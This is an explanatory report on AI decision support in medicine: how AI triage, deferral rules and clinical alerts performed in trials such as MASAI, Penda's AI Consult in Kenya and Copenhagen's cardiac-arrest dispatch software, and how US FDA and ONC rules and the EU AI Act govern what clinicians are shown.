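Suppose one radiologist finds 75% of cancers and two find 85%. If two radiologists read everything, they find 85 of 100 cancers. If the AI gives 80 of the 100 a score of 10, two readers find 68 of those and single readers find 15 of the other 20, or 83 in all. The programme loses two cancers and saves nearly half of the reading. A wrong score does limited damage because a radiologist still reads every image. (The 80 is an invented figure, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening, and 45% of interval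 cancers, had a score of 10.)

Detection rose in MASAI, even though by this arithmetic removing second readings can only lower it. The increase must have come from something else, such as the scores and marks on the screen, the instruction about the top 1%, or better concentration among readers with less to read. MASAI therefore tested sorting and advice together, and its results don't show how either would perform alone.

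The combination carries its own risk, because a radiologist who reads alone and sees a score of 2 has a reason to relax and no colleague to catch what she misses. Taib and colleagues found that readers detected far fewer cancers when a commercial AI had missed them. Those cancers made up nearly a quarter of their test set but are very rare in screening, which may be why this weakness did not lead to more interval cancers in MASAI. The trial also let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone, and it used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one AI product. A programme with less experienced readers could get a worse result.

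### When the AI should hand a case to a human

MASAI always kept at least one human reader, but a deferral rule can let the AI decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Under such a rule, no specialist examines the people the system wrongly clears, so its errors are more serious than a wrong score was in MASAI.

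The simplest rule is to defer whenever the AI's confidence is below a cut-off. This ignores whether the human would do any better. For a given case x, let a(x) be the AI's chance of being right, h(x) the human's, and c the cost of her time, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would just justify it. If all errors are equally harmful, the AI should defer when

h(x) − c > a(x)

Suppose c is 2 percentage points. On a blurred X-ray, the AI might have a 70% chance of being right and the radiologist 60%, so deferring would make things worse even though the AI is unsure. On an X-ray of a patient with scars from old surgery, the AI might have a 92% chance and the radiologist, who knows what such scars look like, 98%, so the AI should defer even though it is fairly confident. A rule that the AI defers whenever its confidence is below 80% would get both cases wrong.

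To use the better rule, a hospital has to estimate h(x), which requires many cases with known true diagnoses that its staff judged without the AI. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Wilder and colleagues did something similar for cancer in lymph nodes. Wilder's team modelled where pathologists tend to go wrong, trained the AI to be strongest there, and had it learn when to ask a pathologist. The estimates can go out of date, because a radiologist who receives only the difficult cases is doing a different job from the one the hospital measured.

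Deferring a whole case also avoids a problem that Jabbour and colleagues found. When their system withheld one score and showed the others, clinicians took the missing score to mean that the disease was absent. Agarwal and colleagues' advice to send most X-rays either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it is a deferral rule of this kind.

Any such rule needs a default for when the software fails. MASAI's default was reading by two radiologists, which is safe but requires more staff. Its control group needed about 1.8 times as many readings per woman as the AI group, so a screening unit that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload would have to postpone readings whenever the system went down.

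## When a suggestion should interrupt, and how alerts fail

An alert has an effect only if someone stops what they are doing and responds, whereas a sorting score changes how a mammogram is read even if nobody looks at the score. The designer of an alert therefore has to decide which patients justify an interruption and whom to interrupt.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients for sepsis, and 20 of them (2%) have it. The software's sensitivity is 80%, so it raises an alert for 16 of the 20. Its specificity is 95%, so it also raises an alert for 49 of the 980 patients without sepsis. Only 16 of the 65 alerts, or about one in four, are right, mainly because sepsis is rare. On a ward where 20% of patients had it, four in five of the same software's alerts would be right.

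The hospital can change the threshold at which the software raises an alert. The table shows what might happen to the same 1,000 patients at three settings.

| Threshold | Sensitivity and specificity | Sepsis patients with an alert | Sepsis patients missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% and 85% | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |
| Middle | 80% and 95% | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
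| High | 50% and 99% | 10 | 10 | about 10 | about 50% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one catches three more patients and adds 98 false alerts. As with a treatment threshold, whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Many wrong or unimportant alerts also cause alert fatigue, which means people pay less attention to later alerts. If nurses respond to 90% of alerts at the middle threshold but only 60% at the low one, they will reach about 14 of the sepsis patients at the middle threshold and only 11 at the low one.

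False alarms are a familiar problem on hospital wards. NHS England uses NEWS2, a score calculated from vital signs, to spot patients who are getting worse, and *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that it produces many false positives.

A high override rate, the share of alerts that operators dismiss or don't act on, can be a sign of alert fatigue. But at the middle threshold, even a nurse who judged every alert correctly would override 49 of the 65, or 75%. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret until somebody has checked which alerts were right.

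Even a correct alert is no use if the nurse already knows. Let p be the share of alerts that are right, u the share of right alerts about something the staff had missed, and r the chance that the operator acts on such an alert. If B is the benefit of acting and C is the cost of an interruption, including its contribution to fatigue, an alert is worth sending when

p·u·r·B > C

At the middle threshold, p is about 0.25. If staff have already noticed three-quarters of the true cases (u = 0.25) and act on 80% of the rest (r = 0.8), p·u·r is 0.05, so the hospital interrupts somebody 20 times for each patient it helps.

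### Designs that failed at Penda

AI Consult, the tool that prompted Njeri to listen to an infant's heart, is useful for studying interruption because Penda tried several designs and its staff described what went wrong with them.

The 2024 version gave advice only when a clinical officer pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that officers used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, with use rising from 4% to 47%. Officers often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Because an officer who is confident but wrong won't ask for help, Obong’o and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives to advice on request.

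Even when officers asked for advice, they often left their notes as they were. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them, but officers changed nothing in response in 62%. Some of those notes needed no change, since the physicians had no safety concern about 63% of the officers' original notes.

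The same review found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, most often an unsuitable drug. Officers appeared to adopt at least part of it in 67 of those visits (58%). The physicians had safety concerns about 547 of the initial notes, and the tool's advice reduced the risk in only 118 visits. This pattern may reflect the effort involved rather than a preference for bad advice, since adding a suggested drug takes a few seconds, whereas correcting a missed diagnosis may mean examining the patient again. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

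For the next version, Penda wanted the model to check every visit without being asked. Korom and colleagues report that Penda first planned to run the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient, and taking them back was awkward. Penda therefore moved the check earlier, to when the officer moves on from a field in the record.

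This trigger caused a new problem. If a red pop-up about the patient's complaint appeared while the officer was typing her notes, she had to acknowledge it before going on. The software treated this as leaving the notes field, so it sent the half-written notes to the model, which could return another red because they were incomplete. Officers could get stuck in a series of pop-ups that made no medical sense. Engineers fixed this by no longer counting an acknowledgement as a trigger.

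At first the tool displayed only red pop-ups, so it couldn't raise less serious problems without interrupting officers. Penda added the yellow bell for those. The green tick saved officers time because, without it, those who saw nothing would wait in case an alert was still coming.

Penda also chose speed over a stronger model. Reasoning models do better on difficult medical questions but take longer. Penda judged that officers would use the tool only if it responded quickly, so it kept GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o became slow when many officers used the tool at once, which Penda discovered by watching them at work. After engineers rewrote the software, the average response took less than three seconds. Penda did not run a trial comparing the two kinds of model, so it is unclear how much quality it gave up or how long officers would have waited.

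### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

In the main period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The paper also reports one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

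The physicians rated notes rather than patients, which may have favoured the tool. AI Consult encouraged officers to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end, notes in the AI Consult group typically had 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The physicians also agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

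The alerts had little effect at first. The model also ran silently for officers without the tool, so Penda could compare the share of visits in each group that were "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. In the first weeks this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who saw the alerts fixed hardly more of the problems than officers who didn't.

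Penda then began a campaign in which experienced colleagues coached the officers, managers praised those who used the tool well, and each officer learned how her left-in-red rate compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% after the campaign began. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable by then, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the campaign.

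A target for red alerts rewards officers for clearing them even when the model is wrong. One officer complained that the tool kept marking injections red even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Officers can also clear a red alert by rewording the note without changing the patient's care.

Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour with the physicians' ratings to see whether the colours meant anything.

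| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A red visit was about twice as likely as a green one to contain an error in diagnosis or treatment, but the colour made no difference for tests. The physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green tick for treatment (bottom row), so an officer who read the tick as approval would often have been mistaken.

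The tool may also have slowed visits. Officers with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, and those without it spent 13.0. An officer working eight hours without a break would see about 29 patients at the first pace and 37 at the second. In the later randomised trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the slowdown might be much smaller.

### No clear benefit for patients

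That trial, by Agweyu and colleagues, enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which points towards fewer failures with the tool.

The two results can differ because the adjustment compares patients within the same clinic, and the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how such imbalance can reverse a result.

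| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 7 of 1,000 (0.7%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 67 of 3,000 (2.2%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Something like this probably happened in the trial, though differences between individual officers may also have contributed, since the analysis adjusted for those too.

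The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that the tool works, because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. NPR, the US public radio network that reported Njeri's case, describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the fall in the adjusted odds, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

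As in the 2025 study, the records improved. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of them more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Better records are compatible with little change in outcomes, because most errors in primary care do no lasting harm. If about half of visits contain a treatment error but treatment fails in only 2%, fewer than one error in 20 can have led to a failure. Removing 13% of the errors might lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%, but the trial was designed to detect a fall to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

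Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts that had interrupted officers in the trial. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In the physicians' view, only 28.4% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were clinically justified.

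In most of the unjustified decisions, officers must have followed too little of the advice. The physicians found 716 decisions unjustified, but officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified decisions were among the 805 cases in which officers followed it partly or not at all. This is strong evidence that officers in real care relied too little on advice that was mostly sound.

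There may be good reasons for some of it. An officer with 11 minutes might ask two of four suggested questions and judge that enough, and a reviewer who has only the record can't see what she noticed in the room. The review also rated the advice, not the decision to make it red, and a suggestion can be appropriate without being important enough for a pop-up. In the 2025 study, 45% of visits by officers with the tool had at least one red response at the start, compared with 35% by the end. An officer who sees a red response in every second or third visit will find it hard to treat each one as an emergency.

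Unlike Penda's campaign a few months earlier, the trial added no incentives for following the advice. Incentives might have increased full adherence, but they might also have increased adherence to the 4.2% of advice that was unsafe or inappropriate.

### Alerts during emergency calls

An emergency dispatcher has much less time than a clinical officer. The dispatcher has to recognise a cardiac arrest from what the caller says, send help and explain how to do chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software in Copenhagen that analysed calls and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, a conspicuous message appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, but she could ignore it and carry on.

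The software analysed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 (0.7%) concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest.

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly cleared (specificity) | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software was more sensitive than the dispatchers, but more than four in five of its alerts were false. Cardiac arrests made up so few of the calls that even a specificity of 97.4% produced thousands of false alerts.

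The researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert on each call that triggered one. Among the confirmed cardiac arrests they analysed, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.15). Recognition took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the software typically raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier than that.

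Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, which is true of the 22 arrests they missed despite an alert. The trial also had little room to show a benefit. The researchers planned it around a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the analysis, so acting on every alert could have added at most 9.5 points. A call that the software flags as a cardiac arrest usually sounds like one to a nurse or paramedic too.

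In the control group, the software produced 2,661 alerts that the dispatchers never saw, and in the analysis only 32 of these concerned an arrest that the dispatcher missed. In the terms used above, p·u was about 1.2%, or one alert in 83. If the small gain in recognition was real, the hospital service would have had to show about 300 alerts for each additional arrest that a dispatcher recognised.

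That might still be worthwhile, because glancing at a screen takes little effort and early chest compressions can save a life. Acting on every alert would take more resources. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that it would have added 54 recognised arrests and 1,519 ambulances dispatched for full cardiac arrest responses, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. This would have raised the total number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%.

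The trial's instructions gave the dispatcher only two options, to ignore the alert or to send the full response at once. Nobody tested a third option, which was to ask the caller again whether the patient was breathing normally. Asking would have taken a few seconds and given her evidence that the software might not have had.

### Alerts that summon a team

Another approach is to send the alert to people whose job is to respond. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. Every 15 minutes, software called the Epic Deterioration Index recalculates each patient's risk of getting seriously worse. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, the hospital's rapid response team, which is trained in critical care, automatically gets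 an alert and can go to the bedside.

Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that scores of 0 to 30 were green, 31 to 59 yellow and 60 or more red. Red alerts went to the team's mobile phones as text messages that gave the main reason. The hospitals alerted the team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor to avoid delays and spare the nurse and doctor extra work. They had also made the software less sensitive after finding that it raised too many alerts.

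After the hospitals introduced the system, the team was called in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. The death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

This result is much more impressive than that of either the Kenyan or the Danish trial, but it comes from comparing periods before and after the change, not from randomisation. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment and 18% after, so part of the unadjusted improvement came from differences between the patients in the two periods. The adjusted fall corresponds to about three fewer deaths per 100 patients, while the team saw about 12 more patients per 100. If those extra visits explained the whole effect, about one in four of them would have saved a life, which seems implausibly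 high. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway could explain some of the effect, as could other improvements in care over the same years.

The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff training and greater awareness of deterioration. The study is therefore encouraging evidence for alerts that go to a prepared team, but it can't show how many of the lives the alert saved, or whether the same alert sent to the patient's own nurse would have done as well.

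A patient whose risk stays high can also set off the same alert repeatedly. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes another deterioration system that updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff when it crosses a threshold. The system then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. Without this pause, one patient could generate 18 pages in that time. But a patient who gets much worse an hour after the first page will not trigger a second one, so staff have to keep watching her. A system could reduce this danger by ending the pause early if the risk score rises sharply.

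### A tool that tired doctors stopped opening

A study in a busy emergency department suggests that if doctors are left to consult the AI when they want, to avoid fatigue from interruptions, they may stop using it when they are most tired. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on the system, SHAKED, which is built on several language models. Over four weeks, researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) identifies the hospital as Rambam in Haifa, Israel.

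Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%) with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% of them five hours later.

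Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue during shifts. Fatigue can explain why use fell from hour to hour, but not why it fell over four weeks, unless the shifts were getting longer. Doctors may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or learned which patients it could help with. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which fits the idea that they had learned when it helped. If they were skipping it mainly in simple cases, the decline may have done little harm.

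Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The developers had told Ynetnews in July that SHAKED cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. These aren't quite the same measures, but the study gives little support for gains of that size. The researchers compared two units, and Yesil doesn't describe any randomisation, so differences in staff or patients could have hidden or exaggerated an effect.

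At Penda, by contrast, use of the on-request version rose over eight months, with training and encouragement from colleagues, but clinical officers still left it closed when they felt confident. Neither hospital doctors nor clinical officers asked for help every time they needed it, so advice on request can't reliably catch their mistakes.

### Who has to act, and whether they can

The four systems differ in who receives the suggestion and in what that person is able to do about it.

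| System | Who has to act | What she can do at once | What could stop her |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, red alert | The clinical officer with the patient | Ask, examine, or change a test or prescription | Patients waiting, or a drug the clinic doesn't have |
| Copenhagen alert | The dispatcher on the phone | Question the caller, send an ambulance, explain chest compressions | She is already listening and talking |
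| Epic Deterioration Index | The rapid response team | Examine and treat the patient | Other calls at the same time |
| SHAKED | The emergency doctor, if she opens the tool | Order a test or a consultation | Fatigue and a full department |

An alert also has to reach this person. During the first month of Penda's 2025 rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues don't know whether the officer saw them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible and the software did not record acknowledgements. A mandatory acknowledgement shows that the alert arrived, but not that anyone read it, since an officer can dismiss a pop-up in a second.

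Alerts can also fail by arriving too late. Some Penda officers used to write up their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so a correct alert about a drug could appear after the patient had taken it. Penda had to persuade them to write their notes during the visit, which for some was a major change in how they worked.

The person who receives the alert also needs enough time to respond. In the sepsis example, the middle threshold produced 65 alerts per 1,000 patients. If a bedside assessment takes 30 minutes, those alerts need more than 32 hours of work, whereas the 20 or so alerts at the high threshold need about 10. With only 10 hours available, a team using the middle threshold can assess 20 of the 65 patients. If it takes them in no particular order, it will find about five of the 16 who have sepsis. At the high threshold, it would have time to assess every patient with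 an alert, including all 10 who have sepsis. The hospital therefore has to raise the threshold, rank the alerts by risk or hire more staff before it makes the software more sensitive.

It also helps if the alert concerns one specific task. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review, found mixed results for decision support, with a clear difference between AI built into clinicians' work and AI that only delivers passive alerts. In one study in the review, predictions triggered prompts for clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their illness, and the share of documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The clinicians who received the prompts could have these conversations themselves. The studies tested different systems on different problems, though, so how the AI fitted into the work may not be the only reason some did better.

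A hospital can estimate most of this before it interrupts anybody. Penda ran its software silently for some of its officers, the Copenhagen emergency service did the same for some of its calls, and both recorded the hidden alerts. From a few weeks of such records, a hospital could estimate how many alerts to expect per shift, how many are right, and how many concern a problem that the staff had already dealt with. It would have to measure how people respond to the alerts after making them visible.

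## What regulators require operators to be shown

A regulator may decide what must appear with an alert before a hospital chooses when to show it. In the United States, the strictest checks apply to software that the law counts as a medical device. Much decision support software is excluded from that category, partly on the condition that clinicians can check its recommendations themselves.

### The US exemption

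Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies the law in guidance that is not binding. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
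2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The first condition rules out all software that reads X-rays, mammograms or photographs of skin, regardless of what it shows the doctor. For software that works from the patient's record, the dispute is mostly about the third and fourth conditions. The FDA illustrates these conditions with pairs of products that differ in one respect. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for the product on the left in each pair.

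| Device rules not enforced | The change that makes it a regulated device | Condition it then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data | 1 |
| Recommends a care plan for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
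| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Reads the image itself | 1 |

The exemption moves the job of checking the software from the FDA to the clinician, so it makes sense only if she can do that job.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January. It still listed the January guidance as current in September. Congress has not changed the four conditions, but the FDA now interprets them more leniently.

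| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | The software was a device, so developers had to offer a list of options | It still fails condition 3, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions |
| Time-critical decisions | Ruled out under condition 3 | Considered only under condition 4 |
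| What to disclose | The tool's purpose, its inputs, how the developer built and tested it, and relevant facts about the patient, including missing data | Much the same, with sources explained in plain language and the most relevant information first |

The FDA previously preferred lists of options because it reasoned that a single answer may encourage more automation bias, according to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note*. Critics replied that the rule made developers invent choices where guidelines pointed to one best treatment, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Others, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA was adding conditions Congress had not written, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports.

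The experiments give little support to the old rule's preference for lists, so dropping that preference seems reasonable. Physicians treating sepsis did at least as well with one recommendation as with a list of options, and radiologists who saw GPT-4's five ranked diagnoses followed a wrong first choice more often than those who saw its standard answer. However, medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice better when they saw probabilities for several diagnoses.

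The replacement is vague. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". A developer has to decide in advance that only one treatment suits a type of patient, but part of the clinician's job is to notice the patients who are exceptions.

Software for time-critical decisions is still not exempt, despite the change on urgency. It failed condition 3 under the 2022 guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* sets out, and it now fails condition 4, to which the new leniency does not extend. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public briefing in March, officials confirmed that software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is still a device. They also said that an intensive care setting does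 not by itself make software a device, that some alerts can be exempt, and that not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails. Each case depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

The FDA justifies this by stating that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The evidence for this is weaker than the statement suggests, since a countdown only slightly increased reliance on AI among the pathologists Rosbach and colleagues studied. The rule is justified even without that claim, because a dispatcher who has seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest can't read how a developer validated a model.

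### Whether a clinician can review the basis

"Basis" can mean either the evidence that a tool works in general or the reasons for its recommendation about one patient. When software applies a written guideline, the clinician can review both. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for a patient whose kidneys have failed. It names the guideline, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A doctor who doubts the result can open the guideline and repeat the steps.

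A doctor can't check a neural network's reasoning for herself. The FDA accepts a plain description of the general method, such as machine learning, along with the data behind it and the results of validation studies. She could usefully learn from this that the developer never tested the model on patients like hers. Otherwise, the information mostly describes how the model performed on other people, and showing overall accuracy has done little to improve decisions. The FDA also says that doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. Developers of opaque models usually offer a heat map or a feature attribution instead, but these have seldom helped clinicians catch errors.

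Language models raise the same problem in a less obvious form. FDA officials said in March that software built on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. A doctor can read the model's written reasons and check any facts they cite against the record, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. It is therefore unclear whether a developer who supplies them has met the condition.

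The two kinds of basis also take different amounts of time to read. Suppose a doctor spends 10 minutes reading about a tool before she first uses it, and it then makes 500 suggestions to her. That is just over a second of reading per suggestion. If each suggestion also comes with patient-specific details that take 30 seconds to check, 20 suggestions a day take her another 10 minutes every day. General information therefore belongs in training or on a page she can open, and the space beside the suggestion should go to facts that could change her mind about this patient. The FDA's new advice to avoid overloading users supports this. The FDA's most useful item for the screen is probably the one about missing, corrupted or unexpected data, because a clinician often knows or can find out what the model lacked.

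The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to do, so a developer does not have to prove that clinicians detect its errors. The guidance says only that some developers may need usability testing. Asked in March what kind would be suitable, officials had no specific recommendations. One direct test would give clinicians a mix of right and wrong suggestions, with the information and time they would have at work, and count how many of each they accepted. This test might be hard to pass, since the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did markedly worse with flawed recommendations.

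### Labels for predictive tools in patient records

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and physicians need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having it, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

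Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to make 31 facts about the tool available. They include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these labels, often called model cards. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the rule covers tools that learn from data. According to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*, the aim was to help users judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. When ONC adopted the rule, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give access to a limited set of identified users. The rule never required the label to appear beside a prediction.

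ONC is now abolishing the labels. It proposed this in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, in October 2026. The duties lapse on 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes the requirement to support the 31 facts, the requirement to give users access to them, and the developer's duty to manage the risks of its predictive tools. Developers may still keep the labels.

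ONC's main reason for removing the label requirement is that few clinicians opened the labels. It also argued that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. When it proposed the rule, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The government expects the whole rule, which also removes many requirements unrelated to AI, to save about $1.55 billion.

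The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the disclosures, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that, without standard labels, they would have to vet the tools themselves. Some commenters said the people who actually read the disclosures were a hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams.

That last objection is the strongest, because ONC's evidence doesn't answer it. The information about low use came from developers, who had an interest in ending the rule, though it is easy to believe that a nurse on a night shift doesn't open a model card. But if a safety committee reads that a sepsis model was tested only on adults and keeps it off the children's ward, the label has affected every child on that ward, even if no nurse opened it. Counting clicks at the bedside would miss this effect. The critics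 have offered an argument about who reads the labels, but no measurement of how often a label changed a committee's decision.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them in its contracts. A large hospital can probably insist on getting them, but a small rural one may struggle to. Nonalgorithmic adds that many tools inside patient records also fall outside the FDA's device rules, which leaves the anti-discrimination rule as the only federal protection. ONC may address the subject again in its next proposal, HTI-6, which could appear before the end of the year, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

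### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous and the data it needs. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. Most of this resembles the American label in that it goes to the hospital, so clinicians on the ward may not read it either.

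Article 14 is about the person who oversees the system. The design must enable her to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The right to override is easy to provide, and nearly every system in the experiments already allowed it. The duty to make operators aware of automation bias is much harder to design for. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study remained vulnerable to bad advice even after a 20-hour course, so an on-screen warning is unlikely to be enough. Malfunctions can be just as hard to notice, and few participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study reported the AI's collapse in accuracy without a prompt.

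Article 14 also warns against relying too much on a system, but not against ignoring one that is right. The FDA's guidance has the same gap, so a screen that led everyone to dismiss good suggestions would not obviously break either set of rules. Yet ignoring sound advice was a common error among the Kenyan officers who used AI Consult.

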